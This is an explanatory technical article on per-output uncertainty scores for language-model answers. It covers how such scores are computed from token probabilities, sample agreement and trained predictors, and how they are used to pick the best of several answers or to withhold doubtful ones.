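# Per-output uncertainty scores for choosing among and withholding language-model answers

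## What a per-output uncertainty score is and what it is used for

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generates fluent answers whether or not they are right. A per-output uncertainty score is a number assigned to a single answer that should be high when the answer is probably wrong and low when it is probably right. Many papers reverse the scale and call the score confidence. People use the score to choose the least uncertain of several answers the model gives to the same question, or to withhold any answer whose uncertainty is too high.

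A score that works well for choosing among answers can be nearly useless for withholding them, and vice versa. Both uses need a score that rises as answers get worse, but choosing compares answers to the same question, while withholding mostly compares answers to different questions.

### How a model generates an answer, and why the next one differs

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) describes the standard procedure for generating text. Given the prompt and the text produced so far, the model computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process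 until the answer is complete.

Every token in a finished answer therefore comes with the probability the model gave it at that step. If x is the prompt and y the answer, made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the probability of the whole answer is the product

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) treats this product as the basic confidence score for generated text, though there are many others.

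A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) gives the usual formula, which divides each logit z by the temperature T before applying the softmax, so that token t gets probability exp(z(t)/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. If two candidate tokens have logits 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being drawn at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5, and 62% at T = 2. The program makes a new draw for every token, and each draw changes the text that later draws depend on, so two runs on the same prompt can diverge early and end in different answers.

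At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, so repeating a prompt gives nearly the same text each time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 1,000 runs of a large Qwen3 model at temperature zero on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" produced 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". A busy server processes requests in batches of varying size, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can change a sum slightly, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is more probable. With software that fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical.

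In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how the chance of a correct answer changed with temperature. They drew typically 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 or more temperatures, from four models. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. Either the model always solved it at temperature zero and did worse as the temperature rose, or it never solved it at zero, did best at some positive temperature, and then declined. Questions of the second kind can only be answered correctly with some randomness, which also produces more errors and nonsense among the samples.

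### What counts as correct

All of this requires a way to mark answers. For code, a program can run unit tests; for mathematics, it can compare the final result with a reference solution. Factual answers take more care to mark. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions built at OpenAI, each chosen to have a single indisputable answer. A second language model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the question of which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The second model should mark "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" incorrect, because it contradicts the reference even though it includes the right name, and "I don't know the answer to that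 question" not attempted.

In practice, "correct" means that some grader accepted the answer, and graders make mistakes. Wei and colleagues put the error rate of their own benchmark at around 3%. Cruder grading makes far more errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared exact matching with human judgment and found that it had rejected 48 of 115 correct answers, typically because the wording differed or the list of reference answers was incomplete.

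### The score and the two decisions

A per-output uncertainty score is a function u(x, y) that gives the uncertainty of answer y to prompt x. According to *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (2024), the score can and should depend on the particular response as well as the prompt, and it must be computed without the true answer, which is unavailable at the time of use.

Suppose a model answers the World Cup question four times, and some method gives these scores (the answers and numbers are made up):

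| Sampled answer | u(x, y) | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| "Wout Weghorst" | 0.4 | correct |
| "Virgil van Dijk" | 0.7 | incorrect |
| "It was Virgil van Dijk." | 1.1 | incorrect |
| "Memphis Depay" | 1.5 | incorrect |

Best-of-N selection draws N answers and returns the one with the smallest uncertainty score u. Here N is 4 and the first answer has the smallest u, so the user gets the right name.

To withhold answers, a system uses a threshold τ. It returns y if u(x, y) ≤ τ, and otherwise returns nothing or passes the question to a person. With τ at 0.6, a system that draws one answer would return "Wout Weghorst" if it drew that answer and withhold any of the other three. With τ at 0.3, it would withhold the right answer too, and with τ at 0.8, it would also return van Dijk if drawn. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026)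 set the threshold based on an error rate that the operator accepts. They score answers to a batch of questions whose correct answers are known, then choose the largest τ that keeps the error rate among the returned answers within that limit.

Some scores apply to the question as a whole. The table contains three distinct names, which suggests that the model is unsure about this match, but that count is the same for Weghorst as for Depay. Lin and colleagues write such a per-prompt score as U(x) and compare it to the variance of a bell curve, which describes the whole curve, while the distance of one draw from the mean describes that draw. A per-prompt score can help decide when to withhold an answer because it can vary between questions, but it cannot help choose among samples for one question because they all get the same score. *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations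 in LLMs* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the two kinds global and local, and uses a global score to flag doubtful questions and a local one to pick the best answer in a batch.

For withholding alone, a per-prompt score may be only slightly worse than a per-answer score. Lin and colleagues measured the accuracy of the remaining answers as they rejected more of the uncertain ones. Per-answer scores typically did better than per-prompt scores, but with Llama 2, a per-prompt score did about as well on two of their three question sets.

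A score's name does not reliably show whether it rates a single answer or the prompt. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, note that some papers use "uncertainty" and "confidence" interchangeably, while others reserve "confidence" for the single response. What the score predicts is not a reliable guide either. Phillips and colleagues (2026) include a small classifier that estimates the probability that the model's answer is correct, but its only input is the model's internal state on the prompt, so it would give all four football answers the same number.

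### Probabilities, verifiers and votes

A score need not be a probability. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes two properties. A score discriminates if correct answers tend to get higher confidence than incorrect ones, and it is calibrated if answers with confidence p are correct about a fraction p of the time. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so Weghorst would still come first if every u in the table were doubled or replaced by its square root. Withholding would also be unaffected if the threshold were changed in the same way. Calibration gives the threshold a plain meaning, so an operator who tolerates one error in ten among borderline answers can set it at a confidence of 0.9 without first testing where it should go.

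Language models are often badly calibrated when asked to state their confidence as a percentage. Wei and colleagues found that the models they tested consistently overstated their confidence, although answers with higher stated confidence were more often correct. A fixed rescaling could correct the percentages without changing the ranking of the answers.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a score can help choose among answers. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example. A model makes two guesses at one question, one of them right, and gives each a confidence of ½. It makes three guesses at another, again with one right, and gives each ⅓. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but they can't help find the right guess to either question because every guess at the same question has the same score.

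Best-of-N selection is older than these scores, and it usually ranks answers with a reward model or verifier, normally a separate model that developers train to rate answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) states the rule as returning the response with the highest reward r(x, y). This is the rule above with the sign reversed, except that the number comes from a different source. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a verifier by collecting ten models' answers to 32,000 mathematics problems and grading them automatically. They discarded the problems that all ten models got right or all ten got wrong, then trained a small model to score right answers above wrong ones.

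An uncertainty score typically comes from the generating model's own probabilities or from comparing its samples, without the training a verifier needs. Kang and colleagues argue for doing without a verifier because reward models often need as many parameters as the model they judge, become unreliable on unfamiliar material, and have weaknesses that models can learn to exploit. The objection about size is now weaker, since Montgomery and colleagues' verifier has 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the model it judges, and scoring 32 solutions took about 2% of the computation used to generate them. That verifier still needed thousands of graded examples. The distinction between uncertainty scores and verifiers is not sharp, since some uncertainty scores also involve a little training.

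Majority voting, also called self-consistency, groups the samples by final answer and returns the most frequent answer, without using a score. In the table, van Dijk has two votes and every other answer has one, so voting picks the wrong answer, although the score picked the right one. With different numbers, the reverse could easily have happened. Voting compares only final answers, so the two van Dijk texts count as the same vote despite their different scores. Two solutions to an equation would also count as the same vote if they reached the same result, even if only one used sound steps. Kang and colleagues point out that voting works only when a program can tell whether two answers match, which a per-output score does not require. Matching is easy for numbers but impractical for essays, where no two samples agree word for word.

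### Three measurements

The most common test of a score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. The table has one correct answer and three incorrect ones. All three correct-incorrect pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1. If the score of the plain "Virgil van Dijk" changed from 0.7 to 0.3, two of the three pairs would still be in order and the AUROC would be 0.67, well above chance, but best-of-4 would return that incorrect answer. The AUROC also depends on whether the pairs come from one question or from many. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four scores on five models and found all of them better at ranking questions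 by difficulty than at ranking the answers to one question.

Selection accuracy is the share of questions on which the answer picked from N samples is correct. The natural baseline is the accuracy of a single sample. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, Montgomery and colleagues' generating model got 51.9% with one sample. With 32 samples, the answer their verifier scored highest was correct 60.8% of the time, and the majority answer was correct 66.6% of the time. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the two methods were nearly equal, at 63.9% and 63.5% respectively.

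A selector can return a correct answer only if the model generated one, so its accuracy is at most coverage@N (also known as pass@N), the share of questions on which at least one of N samples is correct. If a model solves a question one time in ten, the chance that 16 independent samples include a correct answer is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. In the literature on withholding, "coverage" instead means the share of questions that get an answer, which can be called "answer rate" to avoid confusion.

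The ceiling can therefore be far above single-sample accuracy. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that a DeepSeek coding model solved 15.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a software benchmark, with one attempt and 56% with 250. Software tests can identify the working attempt in that benchmark. In domains without an automatic check, majority voting and reward models stopped improving beyond several hundred samples. Sometimes the ceiling is low. In 2025, Phillips and colleagues found that choosing by uncertainty did not reduce Qwen3-8B's errors on trivia questions, because when its default answer was wrong, very few of the other samples were right.

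## Scores computed from token probabilities

The uncertainty scores that need the least computation use numbers the model already computed while generating the answer. Each score requires choosing how to assign a number to every token and how to combine those numbers into one for the whole answer, and either choice can change which of two answers ranks higher. Kang and colleagues write such a score as F(f(P)), where P is the series of token probability distributions for the answer, f turns each distribution into a number, and F combines the numbers.

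### A number for each token

Let V be the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, often more than 100,000. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the tokens' probabilities at one step, from largest to smallest, and let z₁, z₂ and so on be the matching logits. The table gives the main ways to compute a confidence score from these values, using natural logarithms.

| Score for one token | Formula | Probabilities needed |
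|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the drawn token | log p(yₜ), given the text so far | the drawn token's |
| Maximum log-probability | log p₁ | the largest |
| Negative entropy | Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, over all V tokens | all V |
| Self-certainty | −(1/V) Σ log(V · pⱼ), over all V tokens | all V |
| Top-k self-certainty | −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ, over the k most probable tokens | the k largest |
| Logit gap | log p₁ − log pₘ, which equals z₁ − zₘ | the largest and the m-th largest |

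Only the log-probability of the drawn token depends on which token is drawn; the other scores, such as entropy, describe the distribution before the draw. If a model answers with a single token, "yes" or "no", the entropy is the same for both answers, so it is in effect a per-prompt score. In longer answers, entropy and similar scores can differ between samples because each draw changes the distributions that follow.

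Entropy and self-certainty both measure how far a distribution is from the uniform one, in which every token has probability 1/V. This distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions. With the model's distribution first, the divergence equals log V minus the entropy, so it ranks steps exactly as negative entropy does. Self-certainty puts the uniform distribution first. Entropy weights each token's term by its probability, so a few likely tokens determine the result. Self-certainty weights all V tokens equally, so it depends mostly on the thousands of tokens with very low probability.

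*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced top-k self-certainty as part of a group of scores called DeepConf. The paper calls its average over an answer "self-certainty", but this number differs from Kang and colleagues' score of that name. The minus sign in the formula is correct, even though it seems to reward low probabilities. When p₁ is already close to one, raising it further hardly changes log p₁, but the other top-k probabilities shrink towards zero and their logarithms become strongly negative, so the score rises. With k = 1 the formula would include only p₁, and the score would fall as p₁ rose.

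A made-up vocabulary of four tokens shows how much the choice matters:

| Score | Step A: 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 | Step B: 0.90, 0.098, 0.001, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum log-probability | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Negative entropy | −0.43 | −0.34 |
| Self-certainty | 1.20 | 2.67 |
| Top-2 self-certainty | 1.66 | 1.21 |
| Logit gap to the second token | 3.11 | 2.22 |
| Logit gap to the fourth token | 3.40 | 6.80 |

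At step A, the three tokens below the most likely one all have low probabilities. At step B, the second token is more likely than any of those three, and the other two have probabilities near zero. Step B scores as more confident on entropy, self-certainty and the gap between the first and fourth tokens, and its self-certainty is more than twice that of step A. Step A scores as more confident on top-2 self-certainty and the gap between the first and second tokens.

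With real vocabularies, some of these scores are nearly the same. Top-k self-certainty equals the average logit gap over the top k tokens minus log p₁, which is usually much smaller in magnitude than the average gap. Zhou and colleagues, who used k = 20 and the logit gap to the twentieth token, got an average within-question AUROC of 0.615 from both scores. Negative entropy and maximum log-probability were also close, at 0.532 and 0.528, barely above chance. When they varied the rank m in the logit gap on a separate set of responses, the AUROC rose from 0.614 with the third most probable token to 0.625 with the eleventh, then hardly changed, reaching 0.626 with the hundredth. Rescaling the temperature divides every logit gap by the same number, so it doesn't change the order of a given set of answers.

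### Combining the tokens

The sum of the token log-probabilities is the logarithm of p(y | x), the probability of the whole answer. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the mean. Perplexity, a traditional measure of how well a model predicts a text, is exp(−mean), so the answer with the lowest perplexity always has the highest mean. A third score is the minimum, the log-probability of the least likely token.

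These rules can rank the same two answers differently. Suppose a short answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, and a long one has ten tokens, each with probability 0.9.

| Rule | Short answer | Long answer | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −0.90 | −1.05 | short |
| Mean | −0.30 | −0.11 | long |
| Minimum | −0.69 | −0.11 | long |

The sum of log-probabilities penalises length, because every extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one. The mean removes this penalty, but padding can raise it. If the short answer gains ten filler tokens with probability 0.99 each, its mean rises from −0.30 to −0.08 and it scores higher than the long answer, even though it still contains the doubtful token. The minimum stays at −0.69, but it depends on a single token, whose low probability may only mean that the model had several good ways to phrase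 the same thing.

The mean can also hide a local failure in the long traces of reasoning models. Suppose a trace has 20,000 tokens, all with a confidence of 15 except for a muddled stretch of 500 tokens at 5. Its mean is 14.75, close to the 15 of a clean trace. Fu and colleagues instead average the token confidence over a sliding window, typically of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, that moves one token at a time. Any 2,048-token window that contains the whole muddled stretch averages about 12.6.

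DeepConf scores a trace from this local information in three ways. The first uses the lowest window. The second averages the lowest 10% of windows, so that no single window determines the score; in the example this also comes to about 12.6. The third ignores the windows and averages the final tokens, for example the last 2,048. These scores matter mainly for long traces, because an answer shorter than the window has only its ordinary mean.

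Fu and colleagues give reasons for both kinds of rule. They observed sharp drops in confidence around words such as "wait" and "however", followed by errors, and they argue that a trace can reason well and still go wrong in its last steps. On 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 4,096 traces for each, confidence in the lowest 10% of windows and in the final tokens separated correct from incorrect traces better than mean confidence did. The comparison pools traces from all 30 problems, so some of the separation could come from differences in problem difficulty.

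Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing answers to one question at a time. A short stretch at the end of a trace generally distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better than a stretch of equal length at the beginning, where the AUROC was close to chance. When they used the logit gap to score only the tokens of the final answer, the average within-question AUROC was 0.633, compared with 0.615 for the whole response. The improvement is small, and for one of the five models, scoring the whole summary that follows the reasoning worked better.

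Kang and colleagues defend the plain mean. Reward models that judge each step of a solution often take the minimum over the steps, so one mistake gives the whole solution a low score. They argue that the mean of self-certainty has a similar effect, because an early mistake lowers the confidence of the steps that follow. They illustrate this with a single example, which is weak evidence for a general claim about how errors spread. In it, one sample factors a quadratic equation wrongly in the first step. The later steps contain no further mistakes, but self-certainty is lower there than in a sample that uses the quadratic formula correctly. Perplexity does not show this difference.

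### Length, repetition and kinds of token

Confidence scores can depend on answer length even after averaging over tokens. Kang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 64 answers to each question in LiveBench-Math, a set of mathematics problems, and plotted each score against the number of characters in the answer. Longer answers tended to have higher confidence on every measure except self-certainty, which was nearly unrelated to length. Because all the scores were averages, summing more terms cannot explain the trend, so the tokens of longer answers must have been more predictable on average.

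Once a model has generated the same sentence several times, it gives the tokens of the next copy high probabilities, even though they add nothing. On moderately hard problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, Kang and colleagues examined answers from which their program could not extract a final result. Many of these texts repeated themselves, stopped early or went on too long without following the instructions. By perplexity, these texts scored as higher-confidence than answers with a result, and correct answers scored about the same as incorrect ones. By self-certainty, they scored lower than answers with a result, and correct answers had a higher average than incorrect ones.

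A system that selects by perplexity may therefore return a text with no answer in it. A simple check for a final result prevents this, and Kang and colleagues applied one before comparing how accurately the scores select answers. Self-certainty still did best with 32 or 64 samples, so its advantage there did not come from avoiding unfinished texts. They also argue that models cannot inflate self-certainty with long, meaningless reasoning because the score does not depend on length. Their plot shows only that the score had no trend with length in one model's ordinary answers. It does not cover a model trained to raise the score.

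Self-certainty also depends on things unrelated to correctness. Zhou and colleagues sorted about 6.6 billion tokens, from the answers of five models to mathematics and science questions, by the characters they contain. The averages for the main categories were:

| Kind of token | Entropy | Top-20 self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Words and parts of words | 0.54 | 11.7 |
| Punctuation and formatting | 0.24 | 15.3 |
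| Mathematical symbols | 0.16 | 16.4 |
| Digits | 0.05 | 19.5 |

Digits get much higher self-certainty scores than words, perhaps partly because many of them are copied from numbers already in the problem or the working. A solution that writes its steps as equations will therefore tend to score higher than one that explains them in prose. Given the average scores for digits and words, replacing a tenth of an answer's tokens, all words, with digits would raise its mean self-certainty by about 0.8.

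The position of a token within a word has a similar effect. A tokenizer might split the name Weghorst into "Wegh" and "orst". Once the model has generated the first piece, the second is almost certain, even if the name is wrong. For words that Zhou and colleagues' models split in two, self-certainty averaged 12.2 on the first piece and 18.2 on the second. A long name therefore contributes several high-confidence tokens and perhaps one low-confidence token.

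Correcting for these effects has helped only a little. When Zhou and colleagues dropped the later pieces of words and numbers, the ranking of answers did not consistently improve. When they instead averaged each of the four kinds of token separately and gave the four averages equal weight, the within-question AUROC of the logit gap rose for four of the five models, for example from 0.674 to 0.684 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.568 to 0.591 for a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters. The AUROC fell slightly for the smaller Gemma model.

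### Ranking uncertainty against nearby tokens

A fixed entropy value is hard to interpret if the normal level of uncertainty varies between passages. For example, an entropy of 0.5 is ordinary in the middle of a sentence but unusual in the middle of a calculation. *LoRU* (Local Relative Uncertainty), by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (November 2026), therefore compares each token's uncertainty with that of the tokens just before it.

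Two measurements led to this design. The first compared the mean log-probability of the same answer to the second step of a two-step question when it came after the preceding reasoning and when it came after the second question alone. The preceding reasoning made Llama-3.1-8B more confident in 63.7% of 1,042 cases, and whether the first step was right or clearly wrong made no reliable difference. This suggests that an early mistake can't be relied on to lower the log-probabilities that follow. It does not refute Kang and colleagues' claim, which concerns self-certainty, not perplexity. In the second measurement, the entropies of nearby tokens were correlated, but the correlation faded within a few tokens.

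LoRU takes an existing uncertainty value for each token and computes the share of the previous 20 tokens with a lower value, counting ties as half. If 18 of the 20 are lower and none is tied, the local rank is 0.9. The ranks serve only to decide which tokens count, or how much. The final score is still an average of the original uncertainties, which Zhang and colleagues compute in three ways:

- ScanTop finds the five consecutive tokens with the highest average rank and averages their uncertainties.
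- PartitionTop divides the answer into blocks of 20 tokens, takes the highest-ranked token from each and averages the uncertainties of these tokens.
- WeightedAgg keeps every token but gives more weight to sentences with higher average ranks.

Zhang and colleagues applied these rules to five existing scores, with three models and three sets of questions, for 65 combinations. The AUROC rose in 76.9% of them, and the average relative gain was 5.5%. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, those figures use whichever LoRU rule did best in each combination, and a user would not know in advance which one to choose. Picking the best of several attempts also produces apparent gains by luck. Two of the five scores had three LoRU rules to choose from, and the other three scores had two. If each rule were as likely to lower the AUROC as to raise it, independently of the others, the best one would still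 raise it in 80% of the combinations. The rules are related, which lowers the chance level, but 76.9% is weak evidence that the method helps.

PartitionTop, a fixed rule that picks a doubtful token from every part of the answer, raised the AUROC in 14 of 15 comparisons on MuSiQue, whose questions require a chain of four facts. This may be because the rule can select several of the points where an answer first names an intermediate fact. Entropy at those points was typically 1.8 to 3.4 times the answer's median, depending on the model. However, their local ranks averaged only 0.60 to 0.64, where 0.5 would be unremarkable, so the ranking identifies them only roughly.

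ScanTop, which relies on five tokens, can fail badly. On the 30 AIME problems from one year, it cut the AUROC of the average negative log-probability for Qwen3.5-4B from 0.91 to 0.36, so incorrect answers usually scored as more reliable than correct ones. Zhang and colleagues generated only one answer per question, so their results concern ranking answers to different questions, as in withholding, and do not test whether LoRU can choose among several answers to the same question.

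### Scores for diffusion language models

All the scores so far assume that a model writes from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over several rounds, not necessarily in order, using the text on both sides of each gap. The probability of the whole answer is therefore not a simple product of token probabilities. The usual substitute is to mask a random selection of tokens in the finished text, record the log-probabilities the model assigns to the original tokens, scale up the result, and average over many random selections. With 32 selections, the model has to process the text 32 times.

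Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Self-Evaluation for Diffusion Language Models via Sequence Regeneration*, propose a score that needs only one pass, called DiSE. They feed the finished text X back into the model with nothing masked, and read off the probability that the model gives to each token at its own position. For a chosen set U of positions, the score is

DiSE(X) = (1/|U|) Σ log p(xᵢ | X), summed over the positions i in U.

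The model is trained only to fill in masked positions, so it has never learned to copy visible tokens, which would give each of them a probability near one. To test how much the model relies on the surrounding text, Zhong and colleagues replaced one token in a sentence with a random one and checked the model's predictions for that position. In 20,000 trials, the original token was among the five most probable predictions 89% of the time. A low DiSE score may therefore indicate a token that does not fit its context.

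They generated five answers to each question from four sets of arithmetic and mathematics problems, with three settings for the length of the answer, and averaged the results over the 12 combinations. For the model LLaDA-Instruct-8B these were:

| Score | Passes through the diffusion model | AUROC | Accuracy of best-of-five selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | – | 52.2% |
| Random masking, 1 selection | 1 | 0.532 | 53.4% |
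| Random masking, 32 selections | 32 | 0.573 | 54.8% |
| Perplexity from a left-to-right Llama model | none | 0.578 | 54.5% |
| DiSE, last ten tokens | 1 | 0.637 | 57.4% |

DiSE was the most accurate, and its single pass took far less compute than masking 32 times. Its advantage was smaller with other models. For LLaDA-1.5-8B, DiSE's AUROC was 0.592, against 0.567 with 32 random selections, and best-of-five accuracy was 56.6% against 55.6%. For Dream-Instruct-7B, DiSE's AUROC was only 0.544, against 0.506 with random masking.

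The result for LLaDA-Instruct-8B depends partly on which token positions are used. Using all the tokens instead of the last ten lowers the AUROC to 0.592 and the best-of-five accuracy to 56.2%. This agrees with the finding for left-to-right models that the end of an answer is the most informative part. The exception was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. There, the full text gave a higher AUROC at all three lengths. Zhong and colleagues leave open how to find the best positions for a new task.

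### Where the probabilities come from

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute every score in this section, since the model produces the full distribution at each step, but the results can depend on details of the software. LM-Polygraph, a library of uncertainty scores, computes self-certainty from the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary, discarding any that are infinite and reversing the sign to turn the confidence into an uncertainty (*Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.self_certainty*). Many programs set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero before sampling, which makes their log-probabilities infinite. If this leaves a single token with probability one, the formula gives a self-certainty of zero, the lowest possible value, even though the prediction has no uncertainty. The score therefore needs the probabilities from before any such filter.

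Commercial interfaces supply much less. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, developers can request log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. These are enough to compute maximum log-probability, top-20 self-certainty and logit gaps up to the twentieth token, and Zhou and colleagues' comparison suggests that including lower-ranked tokens adds little. They also give a fair estimate of entropy when the 20 tokens hold nearly all the probability. Full self-certainty cannot be computed because it averages over the whole vocabulary, and 20 tokens make up only 0.02% of a 100,000-token vocabulary.

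Even these 20 values are unavailable for OpenAI's strongest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability options from a request unless they set the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering, to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. According to OpenAI, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not support it either, so the same rule would leave them without log-probabilities. Developers can therefore get token probabilities from GPT-6 Sol or Luna only with reasoning switched off, which removes the long traces for which Fu and colleagues designed their windows. Because the interface also hides the text of the reasoning, uncertainty scores for models that always reason have to come from the visible answers.

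## Scores from agreement between samples, self-assessment and trained predictors

Token probabilities are not the only basis for a per-output score. People also compare an answer with other samples for the same question, ask the model whether its answer is right, or train a small predictor on graded answers. These scores need different kinds of access and different amounts of computation:

| Score | Access | Computation beyond generating the answer |
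|---|---|---|
| Answer frequency, Degree, Eccentricity, Geometric Suspicion | answer text | more samples, often 10 to 20, and a way to compare them |
| Semantic Density | answer text and token probabilities | the same |
| P(True) | the probability of one token | one extra run of the model per answer |
| Stated confidence | answer text | a few more tokens |
| Predictor on hidden states | the model's internal values, plus graded answers for training | under a millisecond per answer, once trained |

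How much extra computation agreement scores require depends on their use. Best-of-N selection already draws several samples, so comparing them adds little. A system that would otherwise generate one answer and decide whether to withhold it must now generate many, and with a reasoning model each may be thousands of tokens long.

### Agreement between samples

The simplest agreement score is answer frequency, the share of samples that give the same final answer. In the World Cup example, van Dijk has a frequency of 0.5, and Weghorst and Depay have 0.25 each. Picking the most frequent answer is the same as majority voting.

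Exact matches are rare in free text, so Lin and colleagues instead give every pair of samples a similarity between 0 and 1. These similarities can come from a natural language inference model, a small classifier that estimates whether one text implies another. Lin and colleagues then derive two per-output scores from the graph formed by the samples and their similarities.

Degree is an answer's average similarity to all the samples, including itself. Suppose the two van Dijk answers have a similarity of 0.9 and every other pair has 0.1. Each van Dijk answer then has a Degree of (1 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4, or about 0.53, and Weghorst has about 0.33. If every similarity were 0 or 1, Degree would equal answer frequency.

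Eccentricity is based on the structure of the whole graph. It uses eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian to position the samples so that strongly connected ones are close together, then measures each sample's distance from the average position. Samples far from this average get low confidence.

Semantic Density, by Qiu and Miikkulainen, resembles a weighted form of Degree in which similarity to a sample counts for more if the model gave that sample a high probability. It therefore can't be computed from the text alone, as Phillips and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper on geometric scores.

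Semantic entropy uses the same samples but gives only one score per prompt. It groups answers with the same meaning, treating two answers as equivalent if each implies the other, and computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is a group's share of the samples. The World Cup samples have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the entropy is 1.04, whether the answer being scored is van Dijk or Weghorst. If all four samples had agreed, it would be 0. The value of −log p does differ between groups, at 0.69 for van Dijk and 1.39 for each of the others, but it ranks the answers exactly as frequency does.

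Semantic entropy is moderately good at predicting which questions a model will get wrong. Phillips and colleagues used it to predict errors in four models' default answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and got AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.84. Their own per-prompt score, Geometric Volume, measures the volume that the answers to a prompt occupy in an embedding space. It did slightly better than semantic entropy for two models and slightly worse for the other two.

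With recent reasoning models, the extra samples may not justify the added computation. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on four sets of questions. Semantic entropy from ten samples had an average AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.673 for the mean token entropy of a single trace.

### Geometric Suspicion

Phillips and colleagues designed Geometric Suspicion to rate each answer in a batch by how unusual it is. They generate the batch at temperature 1, with 20 answers in their published examples, and pass each answer through an embedding model. This turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings become nearby points in space. A procedure called archetypal analysis then finds a few extreme points, the archetypes, whose weighted averages come close to all the answers. The score combines three measures of an answer's position:

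- Local sparsity is the mean squared distance to the answer's nearest neighbours.
- Distance from consensus is the distance to the average of the whole batch.
- Usage rarity is high if the answer depends on archetypes that the other answers rarely use. If aₖ is the weight of archetype k in this answer and mₖ is its average weight over the batch, the rarity is Σ aₖ(1 − mₖ).

These measures have different units, so Phillips and colleagues replace each value with a rank. For each answer in a batch of n, they count the answers whose value is at least as high, including the answer itself, then add one and divide by n + 1. The result, p, is small for unusual answers. The suspicion score is −2 times the sum of log p over the three measures. In a batch of 20 without ties, an answer scores 14.1 if it is the most unusual by every measure (p = 2/21 each time) and 0 if it is the most typical by every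 measure. Best-of-N selection returns the answer with the lowest score.

Local sparsity resembles Degree, and distance from consensus resembles Eccentricity. Phillips and colleagues combine them because either can fail alone. In one of their examples the right answer was Indonesia, but there were also tight clusters of samples that called the answer unspecified or unknown, so local sparsity could not identify the right answer. Distance from consensus could, because some samples wrongly named Brazil or Pakistan, which are also countries and so moved the average towards Indonesia. The same effect could favour a wrong answer on a question with no known answer, where samples naming several wrong countries would make a country look like the consensus.

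Phillips and colleagues tested each score by replacing each model's default answer, generated at low temperature, with the sample the score rated most reliable. They used only questions whose samples included both right and wrong answers. The table shows how many percentage points the share of wrong answers fell, averaged over three runs. A negative number means more errors.

| Model | Score | TriviaQA | ScienceQA | MedicalQA | K-QA (medical) |
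|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Eccentricity | −1.0 | 4.9 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| | Degree | 7.7 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 15.1 |
| | Geometric Suspicion | 6.9 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 15.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Eccentricity | 1.0 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 20.8 |
| | Degree | 5.7 | 4.5 | 8.7 | 32.2 |
| | Geometric Suspicion | 6.0 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 31.3 |
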